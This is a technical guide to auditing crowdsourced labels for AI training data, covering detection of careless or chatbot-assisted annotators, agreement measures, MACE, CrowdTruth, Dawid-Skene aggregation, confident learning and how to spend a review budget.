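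No method reliably detects chatbot text after workers submit it. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed such text, the most common signs were a typical AI style and unusually fast answers, each mentioned by 28 researchers. But fast answers can also come from an annotator who clicks without reading. Seventeen of the 44 had rejected submissions, though Velutharambath and colleagues warn that acting on weak signs can punish honest workers and discard valid data. Nine of the 44 had learned of chatbot use because workers told them, so a project may find out more by asking workers and promising that an honest answer will not affect their pay.

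## Finding careless annotators in finished ratings

Checks during annotation miss some careless annotators, and many teams train on ratings that someone else collected. An audit of the finished ratings can still find some careless annotators if the file shows who gave each rating, and more if it also includes the time of each answer and the order in which the annotator saw the items.

The auditor needs several measures, because people are careless in different ways. In *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research*, Biemann, Koch-Bayram and colleagues gave 465 online workers a long, tedious questionnaire. Most measures of carelessness correlated only weakly or moderately with one another. Several participants answered 4 to almost every item, yet correctly answered the three items that specified which answer to choose.

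SIOP advises researchers to set the cut-offs before they analyse the data. Otherwise an auditor can keep adjusting them until an unwelcome correlation disappears.

### Spikes, runs and speed

The audit starts with a bar chart of each annotator's ratings on each scale. A tall bar at the preset value suggests that the annotator left sliders untouched, especially if the charts of colleagues who rated similar items have no such bar. If the form had no preset, the tall bar may be at the midpoint or an end of the scale. Biemann and colleagues analysed 874,434 completed copies of a 50-item personality questionnaire and found that 1,672 people gave the same answer to every item. Of these, 683 chose the midpoint, 885 chose one of the two ends, and 104 chose a point between the midpoint and an end.

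The next measure is the longest run of identical answers, counted in the order the annotator gave them. How long a run has to be to look suspicious depends on how common the answer should be. If a careful annotator rates 1,000 replies in random order, we would expect the longest run of 1s for toxicity to be about 50 if 90% of the replies deserve a 1, and about 5 if 30% do. SIOP recommends counting runs only across items that measure different things. An annotator who gives the same number for quality, humour and toxicity on screen after screen is therefore more suspicious than one with a long run of 1s for toxicity alone.

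Someone who alternates between 4 and 5 has no long runs. The standard deviation of a person's answers catches this pattern, because it stays low, but it misses someone who alternates between 1 and 5. Biemann and colleagues propose an index, Laz.R, that measures how well each answer predicts the next one. For every pair of consecutive answers, the auditor calculates the share of times that person followed the first answer with the second, then averages these shares over all the pairs. Straight-lining scores 1. On a four-point scale, going up and down (1-2-3-4-3-2-1) over 50 items scores 0.67, and the lowest possible score is 0.25. The index flagged every fixed pattern the researchers tried, but it could not detect random clicking. They advise using at least 20 items, since four 5s in a row may well be sincere.

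Time per item can reveal annotators who could not have read the text. A common rule for surveys flags anyone who spends less than two seconds per item on a page. This is far too lenient for labelling, where a 300-word reply takes over a minute to read at 250 words a minute. It is better to compare an annotator's time with the time colleagues took on the same text. Slow answers are only weak evidence of careful reading, because an annotator may have left the screen open while doing something else.

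Even in surveys, checking response speed misses many suspicious answers. The two-second rule flagged 80% of the people who gave the same answer throughout the personality questionnaire, but only 46% of those who did so in a questionnaire about occupational interests. The second figure is harder to interpret, since someone could sincerely dislike all 48 work tasks listed in that questionnaire.

### Entropy and what the items deserve

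Entropy summarises how evenly an annotator spreads ratings over the scale. If p is the share of ratings at each point, then:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all the points)

It is zero for someone who always gives the same answer. On a five-point scale it reaches its maximum of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, when all five ratings are equally common. Suppose an annotator gives 100 ratings, with 92 at 3 and two at each of the other points. The entropy is:

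−(0.92 × log₂ 0.92 + 4 × 0.02 × log₂ 0.02) = 0.11 + 0.45 = 0.56 bits

An annotator who rarely moved the slider could produce this entropy, but so could a perfect annotator if 92 of the 100 replies deserved a 3. Entropy also doesn't depend on which rating is most common, so a careful toxicity rater with 92 ratings at 1 would score 0.56 too.

The auditor has to look at which replies received which ratings to tell these cases apart. Suppose a trusted colleague also gave 92 threes and two of each other rating on the same replies. A careful annotator would mostly choose the same eight exceptions, so kappa would be close to 1. If the annotator's eight exceptions fell on random replies, the two would still agree on about 85% of replies (0.92² + 4 × 0.02²), but kappa would be about zero.

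Eight exceptions are too few to judge the annotator with confidence. The auditor could instead collect 40 replies that several colleagues all rated 1. Someone who leaves the slider at 3 on 92% of replies, regardless of their content, will give a 3 to about 37 of them, while a careful annotator will do so only occasionally. These replies work like golden questions chosen after the rating is finished, though the colleagues may all have made the same mistake.

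### Agreement with others on the same items

Making the same comparison with every colleague gives each annotator an average kappa. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) used this average to audit crowdsourced labels for about 6,300 short arguments on controversial topics. Annotators said whether each argument was for or against the topic, then whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech. The researchers compared two annotators only if they had labelled at least 50 of the same items, and calculated an average only for annotators with at least five such comparisons.

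They discarded annotators who failed 20% or more of the test questions, had an average kappa of 0.35 or less, or answered "yes" to at least 80% of the questions about quality. They then dropped arguments with fewer than seven remaining labels, which left about 5,300 arguments. The limit on "yes" answers suits this dataset only if far fewer than 80% of the arguments deserve a "yes". Using low entropy to find careless annotators has the same problem.

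The audit's best choice was to calculate kappa from the for-or-against question, which usually has a clear answer, so low agreement is a sign of inattention. After the cleaning, average kappa was 0.69 for this question but only 0.1 for quality, where tastes differ. If the researchers had applied the same cut-off to the quality ratings, they would have removed nearly every annotator.

Toledo and colleagues also had new annotators relabel 500 pairs of arguments a few months after the first round. The share of annotators who preferred a given argument correlated at 0.81 between the two rounds. This is stronger evidence of quality than a high kappa after cleaning because it comes from new labels, but both groups of annotators could share the same bias.

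### The correlations without the suspects

The last step is to recalculate the correlations between rating columns without the suspect rows. In the earlier example, untouched sliders in 10% of the rows produced a correlation of 0.22 between humour and toxicity. If the audit removes 7 of every 10 careless rows and 2 of every 90 careful ones, the careless share falls from 10% to 3.3% and the correlation falls to about 0.08. As a comparison, the auditor should also try removing the same number of rows at random, which would leave the correlation at about 0.22.

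Biemann and colleagues compared the 5% of people with the most predictable answer patterns with everyone else. The average correlation between five personality traits that should be nearly independent was 0.37 in the flagged group and 0.13 in the rest. In the questionnaire about occupational interests, the correlations for three pairs of opposite interests ranged from 0.47 to 0.60 in the flagged group and from −0.04 to 0.04 in the rest. The selection method explains some of this difference, because people who repeat an answer will seem to have similar levels of every trait. But the correlations among the other 95% were also closer to those in published studies of the same questionnaires.

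Deleting every row with a 3 on both scales can create a new false correlation. Suppose there are no careless ratings and each reply deserves either a 1 or a 3 on each scale. 20% of replies deserve a 3 for humour, 20% deserve a 3 for toxicity, and the two are unrelated, so 4% deserve a 3 on both. Deleting those replies leaves a correlation of −0.20, because every remaining reply with a 3 on one scale has a 1 on the other. It is safer to choose which rows to delete using something other than the two ratings, such as a click log, the time taken or the annotator's record on other items.

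### MACE and CrowdTruth

Instead of setting a separate cut-off for each measure, an auditor can fit a statistical model to all the labels at once. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, describe a widely used one, which is related to an older model by Dawid and Skene. It gives each annotator a chance of "spamming", which here means labelling without regard to the item, and a personal pattern of answers when spamming. It treats the labels as if they arose in this way:

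1. Each item has one true label, which nobody observes.
2. For each item, chance determines whether the annotator spams. The probability is the same for every item that person labels.
3. An annotator who is not spamming gives the true label.
4. An annotator who is spamming draws a label from the personal pattern, such as "always 3" or "any point with equal probability".

Suppose an annotator spams on 30% of items, always answering 3 when spamming, and gives the true label on the rest. If a reply's true label is 1, this annotator answers 1 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, so a 3 must be spam. If the true label is 3, the annotator always answers 3, and each answer has only a 30% chance of being spam.

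The program has to estimate the true labels and the annotators' habits together. It starts with random guesses about the habits and uses them to calculate how likely each label is to be the true one for each item. It then uses those probabilities to improve its estimates of how often each annotator spams and which labels they choose when they do. Hovy and colleagues repeated these two steps 50 times from each of 100 random starts and kept the result that best fitted the annotators' labels.

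"Learning Whom to Trust with MACE" tested MACE's estimates of annotator reliability on three language tasks with correct labels supplied by experts. The estimates correlated with annotators' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91 on all three tasks. For average kappa, the correlations were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The lowest came from a task where nearly everyone gave the same correct label, which depresses kappa. On that task, a simpler version of MACE reached only 0.44. The better version starts from the assumption that people try either almost always or hardly ever, which poorly describes an annotator who lapses on a third of the items.

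MACE also assumes that attentive annotators never make mistakes, so it treats honest errors and unusual opinions as spam. It doesn't account for carelessness that increases with the length of the text. And if 3 is the right answer to nearly every item, someone who always leaves the slider at its default of 3 fits the model as well as someone who is always right.

CrowdTruth, another common method, scores annotators by agreement. It measures how closely a person's labels match those of other individual annotators and how closely they match the combined label, then multiplies the two results. Agreement with reliable annotators counts for more, and disagreement on ambiguous items lowers the score less. Since annotator reliability and item clarity are each calculated from the other, the program recalculates both until they stabilize. Someone who always gives the most common answer can still score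 well.

### A test on known spammers

To test such methods, researchers need a dataset in which the spammers are already known. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and could use only two. Some projects had never recorded who was a spammer, and others had lost or not released the labels they removed. Three had removed only one annotator each. Projects could help by keeping rejected labels and recording the reason for each rejection.

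In one of the two datasets, DICES-350, 123 annotators judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 annotators (15%) as spammers. The other was a survey in which 207 MTurk workers answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale, and its creators had marked 40 workers (19%) as spammers. Both groups of creators had combined several kinds of evidence, such as attention checks and manual inspection.

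Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by MACE, by CrowdTruth, by average kappa and at random. They removed more and more of the lowest-ranked annotators and counted how many people each method had correctly classified as spammers or genuine annotators. Removing nobody treats everyone as genuine, which is correct for 85% of the people in DICES-350 and 81% in the survey. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine annotator subtracts one, so a method beats this baseline only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

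In the survey, no method ever beat the baseline. In DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat it when they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators, and they did best at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline.

The researchers then replaced the real spammers with artificial ones, who either answered at random or always gave the dataset's most common answer.

| Method | Random answers | Always the most common answer | Real spammers |
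|---|---|---|---|
| Average kappa | Beat the baseline in both datasets | Failed in both | Small gain in DICES-350, none in the survey |
| CrowdTruth | Beat the baseline in both datasets | Failed in both | No useful gain |
| MACE | Beat the baseline in both datasets | Perfect in DICES-350, failed in the survey | Small gain in DICES-350, none in the survey |

MACE failed to detect the survey's artificial spammers because most questions had the same most common answer. It treated that answer as correct, so it rated annotators who always gave it as highly competent. It would rate annotators who left a slider at 3 just as highly in a dataset where most items deserve a 3.

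Most of the real spammers were hard to tell from genuine annotators by their entropy or scores. The few who stood out had unusually low entropy because they gave nearly the same answer every time. This suggests that a method built to find erratic annotators will overlook such spammers and instead remove genuine annotators with unusual views.

Fleisig and colleagues measured how much filtering distorted the ratings by comparing each item's average after filtering with its average among the genuine annotators. In the survey, this error changed little when the methods removed fewer than 5% of people, but grew when they removed more. In DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. The filters also tended to make the remaining answers less varied, and CrowdTruth again had the strongest effect.

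Suppose 80 genuine annotators judge a set of borderline replies. The same 20 always answer "unsafe" and the other 60 always answer "safe", so the true share of "unsafe" answers is 25%. Another 20 people click "safe" without reading, which lowers the share to 20%. A filter that removes the 20 people who agree least with the others will remove everyone who answered "unsafe" and keep all 20 careless annotators. The share then falls to zero, which increases the error from 5 percentage points to 25.

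The 5% limit is specific to these two datasets, which both contain opinions. Where items have clear answers and many annotators click at random, a project may be able to remove more than 5%. The record of who was a spammer may also contain errors. Still, spammers made up 15% and 19% of the annotators in the two datasets, and the methods could not safely remove even half of them. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence from outside the labels, such as timing and questions with known answers.

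### When deletion raises agreement

Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the annotator who agrees least with the others raises agreement, no matter how good that person's labels are. Repeating this step has no natural stopping point until only one annotator is left. A rise in agreement therefore doesn't prove that cleaning worked, though projects often report it as proof.

To build *HelpSteer2*, the successor to the HelpSteer dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators rate chatbot responses on five scales. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

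| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After deleting disputed items | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

In the last step, Wang and colleagues deleted about 10% of the samples because annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness. This removed disagreements without making anyone's ratings more careful, and the figures are consistent with this. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, which is almost the same measure in this dataset (their correlation is 0.94). It rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which the deletion rule did not use.

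The earlier rise from 0.465 to 0.706 is harder to interpret. The researchers clarified how the guidelines apply to difficult cases, which could have made the ratings better. But they also kept only the three closest ratings out of up to five for each response, and their labelling company removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. At least two people reviewed each annotation. The final dataset left out about half of all the annotations.

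Keeping only the closest ratings can greatly raise measured agreement, even if the annotators are careless. Suppose five annotators answer "yes" or "no" by flipping coins, so their kappa is zero. At least three of them will give the same answer on each question, and if the project keeps only three matching answers, kappa rises to 1 although nobody has read anything. The effect must have been smaller in HelpSteer2, because its scales have five points and most of its responses had fewer than five raters, but the published figures do not separate it from the effect of clearer guidelines.

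To measure the real improvement, the project would have one group of annotators rate a fixed random sample of responses under the old guidelines and another group rate the same sample under the new ones, then compare the kappas before deleting anything. Better results from the trained model are weaker evidence. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard test, against 66.1% for one trained on HelpSteer with the same base model, but HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, and its responses came from stronger models.

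Wang and colleagues allowed differences of up to two points because they recognise that some disagreement comes from personal preference. Deleting ratings that differ by more makes sense if they are mostly mistakes. But if they are concentrated on certain kinds of prompt, the model will have less data on the prompts where people's needs differ most.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as noise, because some items have more than one reasonable answer and the spread of labels shows which ones. The evidence comes largely from natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 50 workers labelled each of nearly 500 sentence pairs, and a dataset with 100 labels for each item. In the 100-label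 dataset, annotators still disagreed on most items however many labels the researchers added. If the disagreements were scattered mistakes, more labels should have made the majority clearer.

Some researchers go further and model how each annotator reasons. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* describes a model trained to write explanations in the style of particular annotators. Two people judged whether the explanations made sense for those annotators. One accepted 45.5% and the other 46.0%, compared with 27.0% and 45.0% when the model was only prompted, so training clearly improved the ratings of only one judge.

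Annotators can disagree for good reasons, but they also misread questions and press the wrong button. Weber-Genzel and colleagues accept both points and set out to measure how much of the disagreement is error. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs, with more than one label allowed per pair, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

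One pair of sentences shows the difference between error and variation. In the first, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. In the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought that the second sentence followed from the first, but all four, including that annotator, later rejected this answer. Two others noted that the text gives no maximum price, and all four accepted their answer. The fourth saw a contradiction but rejected that answer in the second round, even though two colleagues found it reasonable.

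Annotators reaffirmed 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (89%). The number of labels, counting each distinct label once per sentence pair, fell from 878 to 749, so about 15% were errors by this standard. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the three colleagues accepted. Even then, the pairs had an average of 1.28 labels each, so some disagreement remained under both tests.

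These increases also come from deletion, but in the first case the deleted answers were ones that annotators had given themselves and later rejected. That is a better reason to delete an answer than disagreement with the majority. It is still imperfect, since annotators saw everyone's explanations before judging their own and may have given in to the others. The sentence pairs also came from a collection chosen for its disagreements, so the 15% may not apply elsewhere.

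Labels that few annotators chose are often valid. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few annotators had chosen them, only 42 of the top 100 were errors, so deleting all 100 would have removed more valid labels than mistakes. When GPT-4, a leading model at the time, ranked the labels after reading the explanations, 46 of its top 100 were errors. Later work such as *EVADE* (2025) uses language models both to write explanations and to check them.

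### Separating error from interpretation

Chew and colleagues attribute wrong labels to three kinds of error. Item error comes from a difficult or unclear item and affects everyone. Annotator error comes from a lasting trait, such as poor knowledge of the subject. Momentary error comes from passing conditions such as tiredness, so the same person might answer correctly the next day. They add a separate term for personal interpretation, where two people consistently apply different but defensible standards.

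Their statistical model adds the three parts together:

log-odds of an error = baseline + item + annotator + moment

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. Chew and colleagues fitted the model to the VariErr data once for each of two definitions of error, and estimated how much each part varies. The table gives these estimates as standard deviations in log-odds.

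| Definition of an error | Items | Annotators | Moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| The annotator later rejected the explanation | 0.05 | 1.19 | Not estimated |

Error rates depend mostly on the item when labels are judged against the consensus, but nearly all the variation is between annotators when they reconsider their own explanations. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own explanations. Under the model, the rate would be about 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above this and 2% for an annotator one standard deviation below.

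Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people, so a single correct label suits this task poorly. Their third analysis, of who accepted whose explanations, makes this less certain. Acceptance differed widely between judges (1.08) and between items (0.97), but hardly at all between the people who wrote the explanations (0.13). The annotators may therefore have differed mainly in how strictly they judged explanations, including their own. Some pairs of people accepted each other's reasoning more often than other pairs did (0.48), which is better evidence for different interpretations, though these pairs might also have shared a shortcut.

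All these estimates are rough because there were only four annotators. The estimate of momentary error is the weakest, because nobody labelled the items twice. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label in two ways and treated the scores as repeated measurements.

A project can separate the causes more directly by having at least two people rate the same replies twice, some weeks apart. The table shows what different results would suggest and gives remedies based partly on those that Chew and colleagues list.

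| First and second ratings of a reply | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator gives 4 and 4, another 2 and 2 | Different interpretations or strictness | Ask for reasons, compare standards, and keep both ratings if both are defensible |
| One gives 4 and 2, others repeat their ratings | Momentary error | Shorten sessions and vary the order of items |
| Most annotators change their ratings | An unclear item | Clarify the instructions or mark the item as ambiguous |
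| One gives 3 and 3, here and on almost every other reply | A default response | Check the click log and replies that clearly deserve another rating |

An annotator who never moves the slider gives perfectly consistent ratings, so a model of stable personal differences could misclassify this habit as an opinion. Asking annotators to explain their ratings helps, because someone who has not read the reply will struggle to give a reason, although they could use a chatbot to write one.

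This approach takes a lot of time. The VariErr annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes per sentence pair for all annotators combined. A large project could limit it to a few hundred items. The sample should include some items on which everyone agreed, since annotators who leave the same default in place also agree.

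## Combining and correcting labels

Some careless labels remain in a dataset after an audit, because no filter finds everyone who produced them. If a project has several labels per item, the way it combines them determines how much harm the remaining errors do. The project can also look for individual labels that are probably wrong and pay someone to check them.

### Mean, median and majority vote

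Suppose a reply contains a threat and deserves a toxicity rating of 5. If two annotators rate it 5 and a third leaves the slider at its default of 3, the mean is 4.33, while the median (the middle rating) and the majority vote are both 5. If two of the three leave the slider at 3, the mean falls to 3.67, and the median and majority vote fall to 3. Each default moves the mean a little, while the median and majority vote match whichever rating most annotators gave, whether careful or default.

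When carelessness depends on length, adding annotators reduces the bias in the median rating but not in the mean. In the earlier example, all replies deserve a 1, and annotators leave the slider at 3 on 5% of short replies and 30% of long ones. The average ratings of short and long replies therefore differ by 0.5 points, however many annotators rate each reply. If the lapses are independent and careful annotators agree, the average gap between the medians is 0.42 points with three annotators, 0.20 with nine and 0.03 with 25.

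This advantage disappears if annotators are careless on the same replies, or if more than half of them leave the default rating on long texts. Default ratings also shift the median somewhat when careful annotators disagree, because the defaults all fall on the same side of it. HelpSteer2 discarded the ratings furthest from the others, a method with similar limits.

Majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable and their errors as independent, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. Neither assumption holds if some annotators always click the default. A project could give reliable annotators more weight, but it first has to identify them.

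### Dawid and Skene's model

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. It gives each annotator an error table listing the chance of each recorded label for each true label. MACE, the related model used to find spammers, describes each annotator with fewer numbers.

In the following example, 10% of comments are bad and three annotators label each comment. One annotator is careful and right 85% of the time, while the other two always click "acceptable".

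| True label | Careful annotator records "bad" | Each of the other two records "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 15% | 0% |
| Bad | 85% | 0% |

The program alternates between two steps, usually starting from the votes:

1. It estimates each item's true label. For each possible label, it multiplies the label's overall frequency by the chance, according to the tables, that each annotator would have answered as they did. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
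2. It estimates each annotator's table, along with the overall frequency of each label. An item with a 60% chance of being bad counts as 0.6 of a bad item and 0.4 of an acceptable one.

The program repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Suppose it already has the correct tables, and the careful annotator calls a comment "bad" while the other two click "acceptable". The first step gives:

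bad: 0.10 × 0.85 × 1 × 1 = 0.085

acceptable: 0.90 × 0.15 × 1 × 1 = 0.135

chance of "bad" = 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.135) = 39%

Majority vote records "acceptable" with no measure of doubt. The model also gives "acceptable" the higher probability, but it puts the chance of "bad" at 39%, nearly four times the usual rate, so the project can mark the comment for review. When the careful annotator says "acceptable", the chance of "bad" is only 2%. Reviewing the 22% of comments that the careful annotator called bad would catch 85% of the comments that are actually bad.

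The chance is only 39% because bad comments are rare. In 1,000 comments, the careful annotator correctly flags 85 and wrongly flags 135. If a second careful annotator also says "bad", the chance rises to 78%. The two annotators who always click "acceptable" have no effect, because they give the same answer whether or not the comment is bad.

Ibrahim and colleagues report how such methods performed on three sets of labels from MTurk. The table shows the percentage of final labels that were wrong.

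| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (relevance of search results) | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bluebird (bird pictures) | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

The model did better each time and took at most a few seconds. But another alternative to majority vote, which assumes each annotator is equally accurate on every class, was no improvement and got 49% of the RTE labels wrong.

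### When the program cannot learn the tables

The 39% depends on having the correct tables, and the labels in this example are not enough to estimate them. The careful annotator says "bad" for 22% of comments and the other two never do. We would see the same labels if 22% of comments were bad and the careful annotator were always right, or if no comments were bad and the careful annotator wrongly called 22% of them bad.

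If the program starts from vote shares, it gives each comment that the careful annotator flagged a 33% chance of being bad. The two steps then reproduce this number exactly, so the program stops there. With four people who always click "acceptable" instead of two, it would stop at 20%. Both figures are only vote shares, although they look like estimates of the truth.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe when the tables can be recovered. At least three annotators must label enough of the same items, and each of their tables must be "non-singular". With two labels, this means that each annotator's answers must depend on the true label. An annotator who always clicks the default fails this condition, so a project with many such annotators needs more than three people per item.

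Small overlap between annotators also makes their error tables hard to estimate. On a five-point scale, each annotator's table has 20 separate numbers to estimate, so 100 annotators' tables have 2,000. If someone has rated 50 replies and only two deserve a 5, the program has only two ratings from which to estimate that row. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) reports that Dawid and Skene's model can overfit, and proposes sharing some of the error estimates between annotators. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) estimates the tables from pairs of annotators, which requires less overlap. In the simplest case, its method needs, for each class, an annotator who is expert at recognising it.

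Simpler models need fewer labels, but many assume that an annotator's mistakes are spread equally across all the wrong answers, which poorly describes someone whose mistakes are all 3s. Even the full model uses the same table for all of an annotator's items, so it averages a person's 5% lapse rate on short texts with their 30% rate on long ones. Some extensions account for harder items, but they require estimating even more numbers.

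The most practical remedy is to include some items with known answers. Testing the annotators on 100 comments that are certainly bad would show directly that one catches about 85 and the others none. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) took this approach when it combined labels from two language models, using 400 human labels to set the starting tables. Good starting values matter in any case, because the two steps can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

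The model also assumes that, for items with the same true label, annotators make mistakes independently of one another. If two people leave the default on the same long comments, the program counts their labels as independent evidence. Some newer methods first sort annotators into groups whose answers are correlated and then combine the groups. In a simulation that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, this produced more accurate labels than ignoring the groups.

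### Confident learning

Most public datasets contain only one label per item, so nobody can compare annotators. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*, instead compares each label with the predictions of a model trained on the other items:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and predict the labels of the fourth, then rotate until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
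2. For each class, take all the items with that label and average the probability that the model gave to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each item, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable one. If there are none, leave the item out of the count.
4. Count how often each recorded label occurs with each chosen class. Items where the two differ are suspects, and the counts give an estimate of how many errors of each kind the dataset contains.
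5. Rank the suspects by how strongly the model prefers another label, then remove them or have people check them.

Models tend to give rare classes low probabilities, so it helps to set a separate threshold for each class. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "acceptable" and 0.4 for "bad". A comment labelled "acceptable" with a 0.45 predicted probability of being bad is then a suspected labelling error, even though the model gives "acceptable" a higher probability.

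Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds every label error under certain conditions, even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat off. One condition is that errors depend only on the true class. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning to pick out suspect labels in well-known test sets, and people then reviewed those labels.

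Carelessness that depends on length breaks that condition. Suppose a dataset has 100 short and 100 long bad comments. Annotators clicked "acceptable" on 5 of the short ones and 60 of the long ones, and labelled every acceptable comment correctly. A model that fits these labels well will give bad short comments a 95% chance of the label "bad" and bad long comments only a 40% chance. The threshold for "bad" is the average of these probabilities over the 95 short and 40 long comments with that label, about 79%. The 5 mislabelled short comments exceed it and are flagged as suspected errors. None of the 60 mislabelled long comments do, because the model has learned that long bad comments are usually labelled "acceptable".

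A large audit found this failure in practice. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco company archives in 16 categories, such as "letter" and "invoice". *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes how seven volunteers checked every page over about two years, and concludes that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of the 3,878 "letters" that received a new label, 84% were memos. Models trained on the original labels learned such patterns and gave high confidence to the wrong labels, so confident learning missed many of them.

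RVL-CDIP, for example, contains copies of a placeholder page reading "image not available". The page belongs to none of the dataset's categories, but most copies are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 copies in the test set, including 11 with other labels. An error detector that relies on such a classifier would flag those 11 labels and miss the other 43, although all 54 are wrong. The errors in RVL-CDIP came mainly from categories that nobody had defined rather than from careless clicking, but a model would learn a widespread default in the same way.

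### How many errors detectors leave behind

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares methods for finding wrong labels. Each method picks as many items as the dataset has wrong labels, and an expert is assumed to label those items correctly. The method's score is the share of the original errors that remain.

The most consistent method trains one model on all the data and averages its predictions throughout training. It then ranks items by how much higher the top alternative label scores than the recorded one. This works because models tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. The table compares this method with the best of eight versions of confident learning and with picking items at random.

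| Dataset | Labels wrong | Errors left: random choice | Errors left: averaged predictions | Errors left: confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 20% | 80% | 7% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, each class confused with one other | 20% | 80% | 6% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote of human labels | 9% | 91% | 23% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, worst human label for each picture | 40% | 60% | 13% | 16% |
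| Clothing1M, labels from the web | 38% | 62% | 28% | 33% |
| Food-101N, labels from the web | 19% | 81% | 35% | 44% |

Both methods are far better than chance, but they leave more errors in real labels than in artificial ones. They also leave a larger share of the errors that remain after a majority vote. This is partly because fewer errors meant a smaller budget, but we would also expect it because the vote has already removed many scattered mistakes and kept the ones that people share.

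No detector was best on every dataset. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier work on tabular data and proposes choosing a weighted mix of detectors for each dataset. A project can test detectors on its own data by having an expert check a few hundred random items and counting how many of the errors each detector had flagged.

### Spending a fixed budget

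In the earlier example, one careful annotator and two who always click "acceptable" label 1,000 comments. Recording "acceptable" for every comment leaves 100 errors. The project can afford either 1,100 more ordinary labels or 220 expert reviews, which cost five times as much each. The figures below assume that experts are always right and that the program has everyone's correct error table.

| Use of the budget | Errors left if new annotators are careful | Errors left if two in three always click "acceptable" |
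|---|---|---|
| One more label for every comment | 48 | 83 |
| Five more labels for each of the 220 flagged comments | 21 | 48 |
| Expert review of the 220 flagged comments | 15 | 15 |

Concentrating the new labels on flagged comments is better than spreading them evenly, because most comments are not in doubt. Buying labels from the same unreliable group wastes much of the money. It wastes even more without the error tables, because a majority vote of the five new labels would leave 88 errors in the right-hand column.

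Expert review does best here, but it is only slightly better than careful annotators and would do worse than them if experts cost much more. If each expert review cost ten times as much as an ordinary label, the project could afford to review only half of the flagged comments and would leave about 58 errors. Adding annotators is also better for subjective ratings, because a single expert's answer would hide real differences of opinion.

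The last 15 errors are bad comments that the careful annotator also called "acceptable", so the expert never sees them. They make up about 2% of the 780 unflagged comments, and a project has to check a random sample of those 780 to learn that such errors exist.

### Language models as a second opinion

A language model can label a whole dataset cheaply, and people can then check the items where it disagrees with the recorded label. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, tested this on two collections of English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two reviewers checked 275 entries from one collection and 100 from the other, and found that about 42% of the translations in each sample were wrong. Gemma 4, an open language model, rejected only about 3% of the correct translations in the first collection, so its rejections were a good guide to the errors.

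With this guidance, people had to review fewer than 20% of the entries to bring the collections to 90% accuracy, compared with more than 76% without it. Human corrections cannot account for all of this gain, because fixing 20% of the entries in a collection that is 58% correct could raise it to 78% at most. The rest must come from translations that the language model rewrote itself. The result may not carry over to ratings of humour or toxicity, which have looser standards of correctness than logic translations.

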